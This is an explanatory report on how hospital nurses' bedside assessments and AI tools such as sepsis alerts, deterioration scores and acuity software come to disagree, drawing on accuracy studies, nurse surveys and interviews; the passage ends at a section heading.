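# When nurses' assessments and AI tool outputs disagree in hospitals

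## The tools nurses work with and the ways they can disagree

Hospitals increasingly use AI tools that estimate how likely each patient is to get worse, develop sepsis or need a great deal of care. These tools are trained on data from past patients, and they output a score, an alert or a recommended level for each current patient. The nurse assesses the same patient by examining, observing and talking to them and by reading the record. Sometimes the nurse's assessment and the tool's output point to different levels of risk or different actions. Somebody then has to decide which to follow, often within minutes and often when a hospital protocol already specifies how to respond to the tool's output.

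Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Roughly nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict risk in inpatients, and 80 percent got at least some of it from the company that supplies their record system. Among hospitals with more than 400 beds, 96 percent used predictive AI, compared with 59 percent of those with fewer than 100. About half of the hospitals that received the survey answered it, typically through the chief information officer, so the figures describe what hospitals have installed but don't measure how much the nurses on a given ward rely on it.

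### What goes in, what comes out and who sees it

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts, so sepsis alerts are meant to come before the obvious signs. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that runs in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Every hour, it uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from its training cases, it labels the patient indeterminate. If the risk passes a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the chart, along with the main factors behind the prediction. The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that sepsis treatment or workup is already in progress,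 or that they will notify the physician immediately. Replying "no infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours.

The most widely used sepsis tools in American hospitals come from Epic, the leading vendor of hospital record systems. The first version used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The second, from 2022, scores every emergency and admitted patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Epic's own count, cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

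Deterioration models predict whether a patient will get worse, whatever the cause. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that an inpatient will need a rapid response team (specialist staff who come to the ward when a patient is failing), move to intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die. At Stanford Hospital, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the index combines 31 measures from the record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 65 triggers an alert to both the patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to hold a structured huddle and work through a checklist. Other hospitals route the output differently. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 comparison by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system,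 reports that rapid response nurses at four of them received alerts on mobile devices. In Canada, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, charge nurses (who run a shift) and bedside nurses used risk information from a system called CHARTwatch to monitor and assign patients. A nurse who disagrees with an alert may have to argue the point if the physician also received it, but can quietly set it aside if no one else did.

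In the emergency department, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency category. US hospitals usually use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A triage tool suggests a category to the nurse based on the information available at that point, mainly the patient's complaint, age and vital signs. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* also describes newer systems that are said to reorder the emergency queue with little human input.

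Acuity software analyzes the health record to estimate how ill a patient is and how many hours of nursing care the patient will need. The scores inform treatment, but they matter most to the people who decide how many nurses work each shift. Half of the respondents to a survey by National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, said that their employer used such a system. The union objects that the scores leave out many of a patient's educational, psychosocial and emotional needs, which also take nurses' time.

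The last group of tools collects its own data. The BioButton, a hexagonal silicone sensor worn on the patient's chest, tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing and alerts nurses when these change. The Visensia Safety Index combines oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, heart rate and blood pressure minute by minute. According to *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*, the index needs at least three of these four signs and smooths out extreme readings that look like faulty measurements, and a value of 3 or more predicts critical instability within six hours. Staff in *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time*, an interview study of wearable monitors, valued being able to follow trends from the nurses' station. Hospitals have also tried microphones and motion-sensing cameras. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing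 back* reports that hospitals now link such data with medical records to direct nurses' care, sometimes before the nurse has evaluated the patient.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Some of the scores used on hospital wards involve no machine learning. The UK's Royal College of Physicians published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and updated it as NEWS2 in 2017. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* lists its inputs as respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. Each input adds points according to how far it is from normal, and a patient on oxygen gets extra points. For example, a patient with a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a pulse of 115 (2 points) and a systolic pressure of 105 (1 point) scores 5, which marks moderate risk.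 A score of 7 marks high risk. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is an older score of the same type. Experts chose the inputs and the points, and NEWS2 does not account for age, frailty or laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out.

A learned model gets its weights from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. A fitting procedure finds the combinations of values that tended to precede deterioration. Such a model can use dozens of inputs and follow trends. Two of the most heavily weighted inputs in eCART, a learned score from the University of Chicago, are the highest respiratory rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours. None of the five other scores that Edelson and colleagues compared includes either input.

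The drawback of a learned score is that a nurse cannot rework it. A nurse who doubts a NEWS of 5 can find the sign that produced the points and measure it again. With a learned score, the nurse depends on the reasons the screen displays, and some products display none. The term "early warning score" covers both types, so readers cannot tell from the name which one a ward has. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an inventory of the AI tools that nurses encounter, leaves out MEWS and the Braden scale (a checklist for the risk of pressure sores) because both assign points by criteria that experts fixed in advance.

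### What a nurse's assessment consists of

The nurse's assessment starts from many of the same numbers the tool uses, and often the nurse supplied them. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes Q-ADDS, an Australian ward score that takes vital signs either from the bedside monitor or from a nurse's manual entry. The nurse can also observe things that reach the record late or never, such as how hard the patient is to rouse, slurred speech, and the look and feel of the skin. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American two more examples: how patients answer questions and how they walk.

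How often a nurse reassesses a patient depends on the ward and the patient. On the geriatric ward in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, nurses measured vital signs at admission and then on the morning and afternoon shifts. They called the physician based on the patient's condition, specific instructions or their own intuition. Q-ADDS calls for more frequent observations when a patient's score is raised, and for immediate contact with the medical emergency team when it is very high. Nurses also see patients between formal rounds, when they bring a drug or help someone out of bed. An intensive care nurse with one or two patients sees them almost continuously, but a nurse with six patients on a general ward may not.

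A score that refreshes every 15 minutes can make monitoring seem more frequent than it is. Unless a sensor or a new laboratory result updates the record, the software recalculates the score from vital signs that a nurse may have entered hours ago.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Disagreements between a nurse's assessment and a tool's output fall into four kinds:

- The tool alarms and the nurse is not worried. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, told Scientific American that she often followed BioButton alarms that led nowhere.
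- The nurse is worried and the tool is silent. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, described patients who are visibly unwell although neither the laboratory results nor the monitor shows it.
- Both indicate risk, at different levels. A triage nurse would give an arriving patient level 2, say, and the tool suggests level 3.
- Both indicate risk, and the action that the alert triggers is wrong for this patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to give routine intravenous fluids after a sepsis alert because the patient's kidneys were failing.

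In Hart's case, an elderly woman had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, a sepsis flag appeared, and the charge nurse told Hart to start fluids as the protocol required. He had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead anyway. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Hart believed the fluids would have harmed her, but nobody tested that judgment. She may well have had sepsis, in which case a study of the tool's accuracy would have counted the alert as correct.

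The four kinds of disagreement are also recorded differently. When an alert has reply buttons, as at UC San Diego, a nurse who disagrees creates a record by pressing one. A nurse who worries about a patient with a low score creates a record only by writing a note or calling somebody. A hospital that counts disagreements from its alert log will therefore find many false alarms and hardly any cases where the tool failed to alert, however common each actually is.

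### How to read the accuracy figures

Research on these tools uses a few measures, most of which can be calculated from one small table. Suppose a ward has 100 patients, 5 of whom will deteriorate within a day, and the tool raises an alarm for 20 of the 100.

| | Deteriorates | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| No alarm | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the tool alarms, here 4 of 5, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it does not alarm, here 79 of 95, or 83 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 4 of 20, or 20 percent. The tool can therefore catch most of the patients in danger, but a nurse who answers its alarms will find that four in five are false. These figures resemble those for COMPOSER, whose developers set its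 threshold for a sensitivity of 80 percent, at which earlier work had found a positive predictive value of 20.1 percent.

Positive predictive value rises as the event becomes more common. If 20 of the 100 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 16 true alarms and about 13 false ones, so more than half would be correct. Positive predictive value also depends on what counts as one prediction. For Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues report a value of 13 to 26 percent when they count whole hospital stays, and 2 to 4 percent when they count single scores and check whether sepsis followed within four hours.

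The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, independent of any alarm threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that the score ranks every such pair correctly. The AUROC does not fall when deterioration is rare, so a score with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

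Edelson and colleagues compared four scores across 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6 percent of which included a death on the ward or a transfer from the ward to intensive care. The AUROCs looked fairly close, at 0.895 for eCART, 0.829 for NEWS, 0.828 for the commercial Rothman Index and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index. But at thresholds where each score had a sensitivity of about 50 percent, the share of correct alerts was 17.3 percent for eCART, 9.5 percent for NEWS, 6.9 percent for Rothman and 6.3 percent for Epic. Edelson and Churpek have a financial interest in eCART, so its first place should be treated with some caution. A more surprising result, which does not favor their product, is that NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, did better than two commercial learned models. This is not settled, because two earlier studies that defined deterioration differently found that Epic's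 index did better than NEWS.

All of these measures count a correct alert the same way, whether the nurse was already worried about the patient or nobody expected it. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell these cases apart.

A hospital's choice of threshold determines whether it gets more false alarms or more missed events. Stanford chose 65 after a validation study in which positive predictive value and sensitivity were both 20 percent, meaning that four in five alerts were false and four in five of the events the tool was meant to predict occurred without an alert. A false alarm can lead to antibiotics or fluids that the patient does not need. It also takes up staff attention. Policy at Mitchell's hospital requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, which he says pulls nurses away from patients already flagged as high risk. After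 enough false alarms, staff stop attending to alerts, including correct ones, an effect known as alert fatigue.

When a tool fails to flag a deteriorating patient, the harm comes from delayed care. Patients whose escalation (the call to a senior clinician or a rapid response team) comes late die more often and stay longer in the hospital. Earlier research suggests that moving patients to intensive care within four to six hours of when they first meet the criteria for deterioration may improve outcomes. A low score can delay that move if staff take it to mean that a worried nurse has no reason to call.

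## What nurses report in surveys and interviews

Hospital alert logs miss most cases in which a nurse is worried but the tool does not alarm, so the main way to learn about them is to ask nurses. Unions, consultants, a hiring company and academic researchers have surveyed or interviewed nurses since 2024. Their results seem to conflict. In one survey, most nurses distrust how their employer introduces AI, while in another, most nurses who use AI are satisfied with it. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who answered and which software they had in mind.

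### How many nurses see a mismatch

Over 2,300 members of National Nurses United answered the union's survey between January 18 and March 4, 2024. Of the half whose employers used acuity software, 69 percent, or roughly 800 nurses, said their own assessments did not match the computed acuity. The union's press release doesn't include a response rate or a description of how the union recruited respondents, and members with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

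The 69 percent is a share of nurses, not of assessments, so it doesn't show how often assessments and scores disagree. Suppose 100 nurses each compare their own assessment with the computed score for 100 patients, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. If 69 of the nurses disagree with 5 scores each and the other 31 disagree with none, there are 345 mismatches, or 3.5 percent. If the same 69 nurses disagree with 60 scores each, there are 4,140 mismatches, or 41 percent. A survey that asks nurses whether their assessments match the scores would give 69 percent in both cases. It also can't show how large the gaps were, or whether the nurse or the software was more accurate.

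Later accounts have made the figure harder to interpret. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's own magazine, states that about half of nurses work where AI determines acuity and that about two-thirds of nurses found a mismatch. It omits that the two-thirds are a share of that half. Readers could conclude that two-thirds of all the nurses surveyed reported a mismatch, and then that the software gets two-thirds of patients wrong.

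The nurses mostly complain that the software scores patients too low, which leaves the next shift short of staff. Cathy Kennedy, a Kaiser Permanente nurse in Roseville, California, and a vice president of the union, said this happened every day in unit after unit. According to Hwang, the software analyzes what nurses have charted every four to five hours and uses it to predict staffing for the next shift, so when a nurse is too busy to chart, the ward looks quieter than it is. Kaiser nurses told her that the scores did not properly count the hours spent on continuous bladder irrigation or intravenous immunoglobulin, which both require a nurse to return to the room repeatedly. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse in San Francisco, said she teaches patients from admission onward but gets credit for it only once the patient has an active discharge.

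A hospital could check claims like these against its own scoring rules. They also show that many of the mismatches are about how much work a patient requires, and a patient can need many hours of nursing without being in danger. The 69 percent figure therefore can't be applied to sepsis alerts or deterioration scores, which the question did not cover.

The union also asked about handoffs, the reports that one nurse gives the next at a change of shift. Around 12 percent of respondents said a computer generated theirs with the help of AI. Among nurses whose employers use automated handoffs, 48 percent, or only about 130 people, said the reports did not match their assessment. Jeff Breslin, a nurse at University of Michigan Health-Sparrow in Lansing and another vice president of the union, said he had seen reports that omitted a patient's COVID-19 or severely weakened immune system. He told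 Hwang that one automated handoff left out a drug that a colleague had charted in an unexpected part of the record. Breslin knew that the patient's condition normally called for certain drugs, so he searched the notes and found the entry. Otherwise, he said, he could have given a harmful dose.

Nurses outside the union and outside the United States also describe mismatches. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), Mao, Liu and colleagues interviewed 18 triage nurses at two large Shanghai hospitals between September and December 2025. Ten had used an AI triage tool, and the other eight spoke about one they expected or imagined. Some of the users had found that the tool's results did not match the patient's actual condition, which they blamed partly on the information it collects at the start. One nurse wanted it to ask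 patients more specific questions about their complaint. Nurses also doubted that it could classify complicated cases.

Mao and colleagues' eighteen interviews can't show how often an AI triage tool misjudges a patient. The sample was probably biased in the tool's favor, because one of the two hospitals had already adopted a system and head nurses helped find the participants. The researchers warn that both facts may have affected what nurses were willing to say. Criticism from these nurses is therefore harder to dismiss as a bargaining tactic.

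### Whether nurses can change the output

National Nurses United asked nurses whether they could change the outputs of two kinds of tool. Among nurses whose hospitals use devices that capture images and sound to produce outputs such as pain scores and wound assessments, 29 percent said they could not change the result. Among those whose hospitals use a score to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent said they could not modify the score. The press release does not give the number of nurses in either group, so neither percentage can be converted to a share of all respondents. Hwang again omits that the figure covers only nurses whose hospitals use the tool, and writes that 29 percent of nurses could not override the AI.

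A nurse who can't edit a deterioration score doesn't necessarily have to act on it, and can usually still call a physician. It is more serious when nobody on the ward can change an acuity score, because that score may determine how many nurses work the next shift even if the nurses on duty disagree with it.

Only 38 percent of nurses felt safe overriding AI in an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by the survey firm Black Book Research, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Of the nurses polled, 66 percent used predictive risk alerts and 59 percent used staffing and acuity algorithms. Fifty-six percent said that managers treat AI output as objective even when context is missing, and 57 percent had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions.

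A random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. TechTarget doesn't say how Black Book found its respondents, so the true uncertainty is larger. Diaz (2026) reports on the same survey in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* and adds no second sample.

In the Shanghai interviews, nurses who had used the triage tool told Mao and colleagues that they could adjust its result when it conflicted with their own judgment. But no rule set limits on these adjustments or established who would be liable if a patient was harmed. The researchers think junior nurses may therefore follow the tool, and senior nurses may hesitate to correct it for fear of a dispute afterward.

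Nurses and a hospital company have directly contradicted each other about scheduling software. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, published Wells and Park's inventory of nursing AI in November 2026. Their evidence came from a small group. According to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All participants belonged to National Nurses United. "Susan," the nurse whose shift opens the report, is a fictional composite based on participants' accounts.

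Much of the discussion concerned Timpani, software that HCA Healthcare developed with the data analytics company Palantir and uses in more than 130 hospitals. It forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead from expected patient demand and workers' preferences. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, under the pseudonym Luke, said nobody at his facility could change the schedules, because a team in Nashville controlled them and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can modify or override schedules when patient care requires it. Both statements could be accurate if leaders have a power they seldom use or that Luke did not know about.

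HCA also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the software's impact. HCA is right that these comments can't show how common the experiences are. Wells and Park acknowledge this, and say they also can't tell whether for-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals differ. HCA told El Financiero that its nurses get 98 percent of their shift preferences, but that figure doesn't address the nurses' complaint, because a ward can honor every preference and still have too few nurses on duty.

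WGCU's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports that the union later surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and concluded that the software makes understaffed shifts, or shifts without the right mix of skills, more likely. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, said her department now starts with fewer staff, gets extra help when it isn't needed and is short-staffed at busy times, which delays laboratory tests and medications. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths. Neither side gave WGCU staffing or outcome figures from before and after the change. The union represents more than 10,000 nurses at 20 HCA facilities, and the dispute came as 18 of those facilities were just beginning contract negotiations, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir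 app* (2026).

### Being watched by the same systems

In the Black Book survey, 65 percent of nurses felt that at least one AI system watched or tracked them, and 51 percent said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, according to TechTarget. Just over half had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of their care to avoid negative flags. Almost half used workarounds to reduce alerts, and a third said they were less willing to report a near miss (an error that could have harmed a patient but did not).

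If these answers are typical, they make disagreements harder to study. A tool that reads the health record depends on when nurses chart, so a nurse who charts to satisfy one system may distort the data that another uses. Near-miss reports are also one of the few ways a hospital could learn that an alert misled someone. But the finding about near misses comes from this survey alone, and nurses' stated willingness to report doesn't measure how many reports they file.

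Nurses in a different job have also described feeling watched. Seven current and former Kaiser nurses who answer advice and triage calls spoke to CalMatters for *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). They said that managers routinely criticized calls longer than 15 minutes, that software tried to predict each day whether they were being unproductive, and that Kaiser had used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a union steward, described staying on the line with a suicidal patient for more than an hour until the police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average call time for weeks. She had not seen Kaiser fire anyone over call length. Kaiser denied that it uses average call time to assess performance. The nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract with Kaiser, and AI was likely to be an issue.

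### Two accounts of patient monitoring

Surveys record a disagreement only as a ticked box. Two nurses have described at length their experiences of working with a monitoring tool, and the hospital responded in both cases.

UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton chest sensor in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational." Before the rollout, Melissa Beebe, who had worked at UC Davis for 17 years and represented the California Nurses Association there, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders. She and her colleagues wanted to know how the device worked on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers and that nurses who asked questions came across as resistant to technology.

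The leaders said the device could help catch hemorrhagic strokes (bleeding in the brain) early, which patients on that unit were at particular risk of having. Beebe disagreed. Changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, she said, when the patient may already be dying. A nurse would first notice that the patient was hard to rouse, slurring words or losing balance, and the BioButton measures none of these.

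The BioButton's alerts showed nurses that vital signs had changed but gave few specifics. Beebe already kept a mental list of patients who worried her, and the alerts added little to it. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year because, according to Beebe, nurses were noticing the really sick patients much faster than the device was. UC Davis Health said in a statement that it had piloted the BioButton alongside existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over them.

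The hospital's statement supports Beebe's view that the device added little, but not her claim that nurses were faster. Neither Beebe nor the hospital gave figures for how many alerts were false or how many patients the nurses spotted first. The device probably added little partly because transplant patients already had other monitors. A continuous sensor might add more on a general ward, where nurses measure vital signs only a few times a day.

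Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse and rapid response team member at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that roughly half of the alerts from the hospital's central monitoring team are false. He told Hwang in 2024 that false alerts could take nearly an hour of his time. He has to call the attending physician, who has to respond, and then both write a report.

He was more troubled by the patients the system misses. He said it "doesn't really catch the problem patients" and so gives "a false sense of security." He finds the sickest patients by going around the wards and asking nurses whether they have concerns. Two years later, he told Scientific American that his colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts. Kaiser said in a statement that its monitoring tools are meant to support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously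 monitors the systems.

Mitchell's estimate reflects less badly on the tool than it seems to, because it implies a positive predictive value of 50 percent, compared with about 20 percent in the validation work behind the thresholds at Stanford and UC San Diego. Kaiser's central team may screen out weak alerts before passing them on, or Mitchell may be more generous than a researcher in counting alerts as correct. He was also estimating from memory, and a false alert that took up an hour on a bad night may be easier to remember than an alert that led to a transfer an hour earlier.

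His complaint about missed patients is harder to assess. A rapid response nurse who asks colleagues for their concerns will hear about patients the tool did not flag, but will hear less about patients whom neither the tool nor the nurses flagged. To test the complaint, Kaiser would have to list every patient who deteriorated and check whether the alert or the nurse's concern came first, and its statement does not include such a count.

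Other nurses gave similar but less detailed accounts. Beebe told Hwang that she had sent patients to intensive care without any sepsis alert, and the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient was objecting to a treatment that an alert had triggered. A focus group participant in Nevada, identified by the pseudonym Alex, told Wells and Park that his hospital had replaced the staff who sat with patients at risk of falling. El Financiero reports that a single remote worker watched patients in five facilities instead. Alex believed the worker was in Oregon, and he did not know how many patients that person had to watch.

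### What nurses value in the tools

Nurses who criticize these tools rarely object to all of them. Those who spoke to Scientific American consistently said that they did not oppose technology, and many said they would welcome carefully validated tools that clearly improved care. Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes National Nurses United as one of the most forceful labor opponents of AI in its members' workplaces, but notes that the union accepts in principle that AI could help them.

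The Shanghai nurses told Mao and colleagues that the triage tool quickly matches a patient to the classification criteria and shortens the time they need to decide. They also liked that it applies the same standard to everyone, which reduces differences between experienced and inexperienced nurses and errors from fatigue. Convenience also mattered to them. One nurse recalled so many pop-up windows during a single entry that five or six patients were waiting by the time it was finished.

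At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients are likely to develop bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who is now the health system's chief digital transformation officer, told Scientific American that staff use it widely, partly because the nurse who proposed it trains her peers. Freeman has an interest in the program's success, and wide use doesn't show that the predictions are right.

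Surveys by consultants and companies report more favorable views. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, a 2026 survey of more than 500 US nurses, over 80 percent said that AI can improve patient care at least somewhat, though only 16 percent thought it could improve care significantly. In an earlier McKinsey survey, *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*, 64 percent wanted more AI tools in their work, and 23 percent felt uncomfortable about what AI could mean for patient care. Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) found that 44 percent of nurses used AI at work, up from 15 percent a year earlier, and that 86 percent of those users were satisfied. McKinsey advises health systems on adopting technology. Incredible Health runs a hiring platform and tells employers in its report that AI use will keep rising.

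These numbers mostly concern different software from the union's, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A nurse can like a program that drafts discharge instructions and still find the ward's sepsis alert useless. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that nearly two-thirds of the nurses in the Incredible Health survey who used AI turned to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that the most common purposes were charting and preparing materials for patients. Only 13 percent used AI for clinical decision support, the category closest to sepsis alerts and risk scores. McKinsey also found AI use concentrated in documentation and medication management.

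Nurses are warier of clinical uses of AI than of other uses when surveys ask about them separately. In a March 2024 American Nurses Foundation survey, charted in McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, 38 percent of nurses rated AI "very risky" for improving diagnosis and clinical decision support, compared with 18 percent for improving productivity. In McKinsey's own 2026 survey, the most common concern was the accuracy of AI outputs, which 33 percent of respondents named. Lack of knowledge fell from the third most common concern in 2024 to the sixth.

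Training may still be a weak point. In a nurse.org survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60 percent of the nurses with any exposure to AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. A nurse who has never learned what a tool leaves out may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

Nurses in these studies often approve of AI on the condition that it does not replace their own judgment. Rossetti (2026), a co-inventor of the CONCERN early warning technology, quotes a nurse from a national research sample who welcomed AI but thought it "shouldn't be the end all be all." The 118 nurse managers surveyed for Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026) were open to AI in documentation if it cut duplicate charting, left nurses in control and did not shift legal risk onto bedside staff.

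### Which claims have independent support

Several of these sources draw on the same union or the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. National Nurses United ran the 2024 survey and the Timpani survey, publishes the magazine in which Hwang wrote, and supplied every participant in Wells and Park's focus groups. Beebe represents nurses for an affiliate of the union, and she and Mitchell appear in both the union's magazine and Scientific American.

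Nurses in Shanghai, who have no connection to the American union, also report that a tool's output sometimes doesn't fit the patient, so that claim has independent support. So does the claim that nurses are unsure of their standing when they override a tool, which nurses reported in both the Shanghai interviews and the Black Book survey. Surveys by organizations with quite different interests found that nurses approve of AI in general but doubt its accuracy. Some Black Book respondents and some of Kaiser's telephone nurses said they felt watched.

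Other claims each rest on a single source. Only National Nurses United gives figures for acuity mismatches and automated handoffs, and only the union and nurses speaking through it say that acuity software regularly scores patients too low. Black Book is the only source for the share of nurses who feel safe overriding AI tools and for nurses' reluctance to report near misses. Mitchell's estimate of false alerts is based on his experience at one hospital.

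None of these surveys or interviews linked nurses' answers to the tool's score at the time or to the patient's outcome. They can show that nurses notice disagreements and that many feel exposed when they act on their own assessment. To find out whether the nurse or the tool was right, researchers would have to record the nurse's assessment and the tool's output before the outcome was known.

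## Why the nurse and the tool reach different conclusions

A nurse and an AI tool can disagree about a patient without either being wrong, because they use different information and often assess different things. Either can also be mistaken.

### One patient, from bedside to score

Suppose a 74-year-old woman is on a medical ward with pneumonia. She also has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that can keep blood oxygen low. At 2 p.m. her nurse records 22 breaths a minute, a pulse of 96, a systolic blood pressure of 118, a temperature of 37.6°C and an oxygen saturation of 90 percent without extra oxygen. The nurse also notices that the woman's skin is clammy and that she now answers in single words, though she chatted through breakfast. Her answers still make sense, so the nurse records her as alert.

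Suppose a nurse takes a woman's readings at 2:00 but doesn't enter them until 2:40 because two other patients need attention first. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* describes a hospital where nurses type observations into a handheld device, which assigns a time stamp only once the set is complete. A device like that would date the woman's readings 40 minutes too late.

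The software then computes a NEWS2 score. Her breathing rate adds 2 points and her pulse adds 1, while her blood pressure, temperature and alertness add none. Her oxygen saturation of 90 percent adds 3 points on the standard scale but 0 on the scale for patients whose lung disease keeps their saturation low. Her total is therefore 6 (moderate risk) or 3 (low risk), depending on which scale someone has selected for her.

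A learned model would also use the patient's diagnoses, her medications and that morning's blood tests. Suppose it gives her 12 out of 100 and the hospital's alert threshold is 18, so no alert appears. The nurse thinks the patient needs a physician now because of her clammy skin and one-word answers, which neither score included.

### What the record leaves out or gets wrong

A triage nurse can notice a patient's skin, gait and manner of answering, which tools rarely use as inputs. The nurse can also hear from relatives how the patient usually is, and from the ambulance crew how the patient looked an hour earlier. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) compared nurses' triage categories with five fixed-rule early warning scores across 361,927 adult visits in Rome. They point out that some dangerous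 conditions begin with nearly normal vital signs, and cite another study in which half of the emergency patients who needed time-critical treatment never reached the usual NEWS2 threshold.

Nurses record some of these observations, but as free text. Deterioration models often use only structured fields such as vital signs and laboratory results, according to *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. A note reading "clammy, not herself" would not change the score from such a model. Researchers are trying to use more free text. Steitz, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, trained a model on pager messages between staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

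A patient's chart can also include a vital sign without the event that explains it. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) draws on interviews with 15 clinicians, six of them bedside nurses, at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. One nurse complained of alerts that fire at every small change in heart rate. The nurse said a patient's heart rate might be 120 because the patient is out of bed for the first time in two weeks. The chart may not mention that the patient got up.

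Missing entries can also make a model underestimate a patient's risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's second sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system. When nobody had charted how a patient was receiving oxygen, the model treated the patient as breathing room air. A patient who needs four liters of oxygen a minute to reach a saturation of 95 percent would then look like one who reaches it unaided. The nurse, who can see the tubing, would judge the patient to be at higher risk than the tool's score indicates.

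Early in a stay, a tool may have too little data to produce a reliable score. Epic advises against using the second model's scores in the first hour until a blood count is available. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, between 10 and 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria before then. A nurse who suspects sepsis in one of those patients at that point has no usable score to compare with their own assessment.

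Chronic illness creates a different problem, because the entry is correct but its meaning depends on the patient. The woman with COPD may have had a saturation of 90 percent for years. Conversely, NEWS2 gives no points for any systolic pressure from 111 to 219, so a man whose pressure is normally 165 scores 0 for it when it falls to 115. A nurse who cared for him the day before would notice the drop. A learned model that uses diagnoses and earlier readings can adjust for some of this if they are in the record.

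### What the tool predicts and when it alerts

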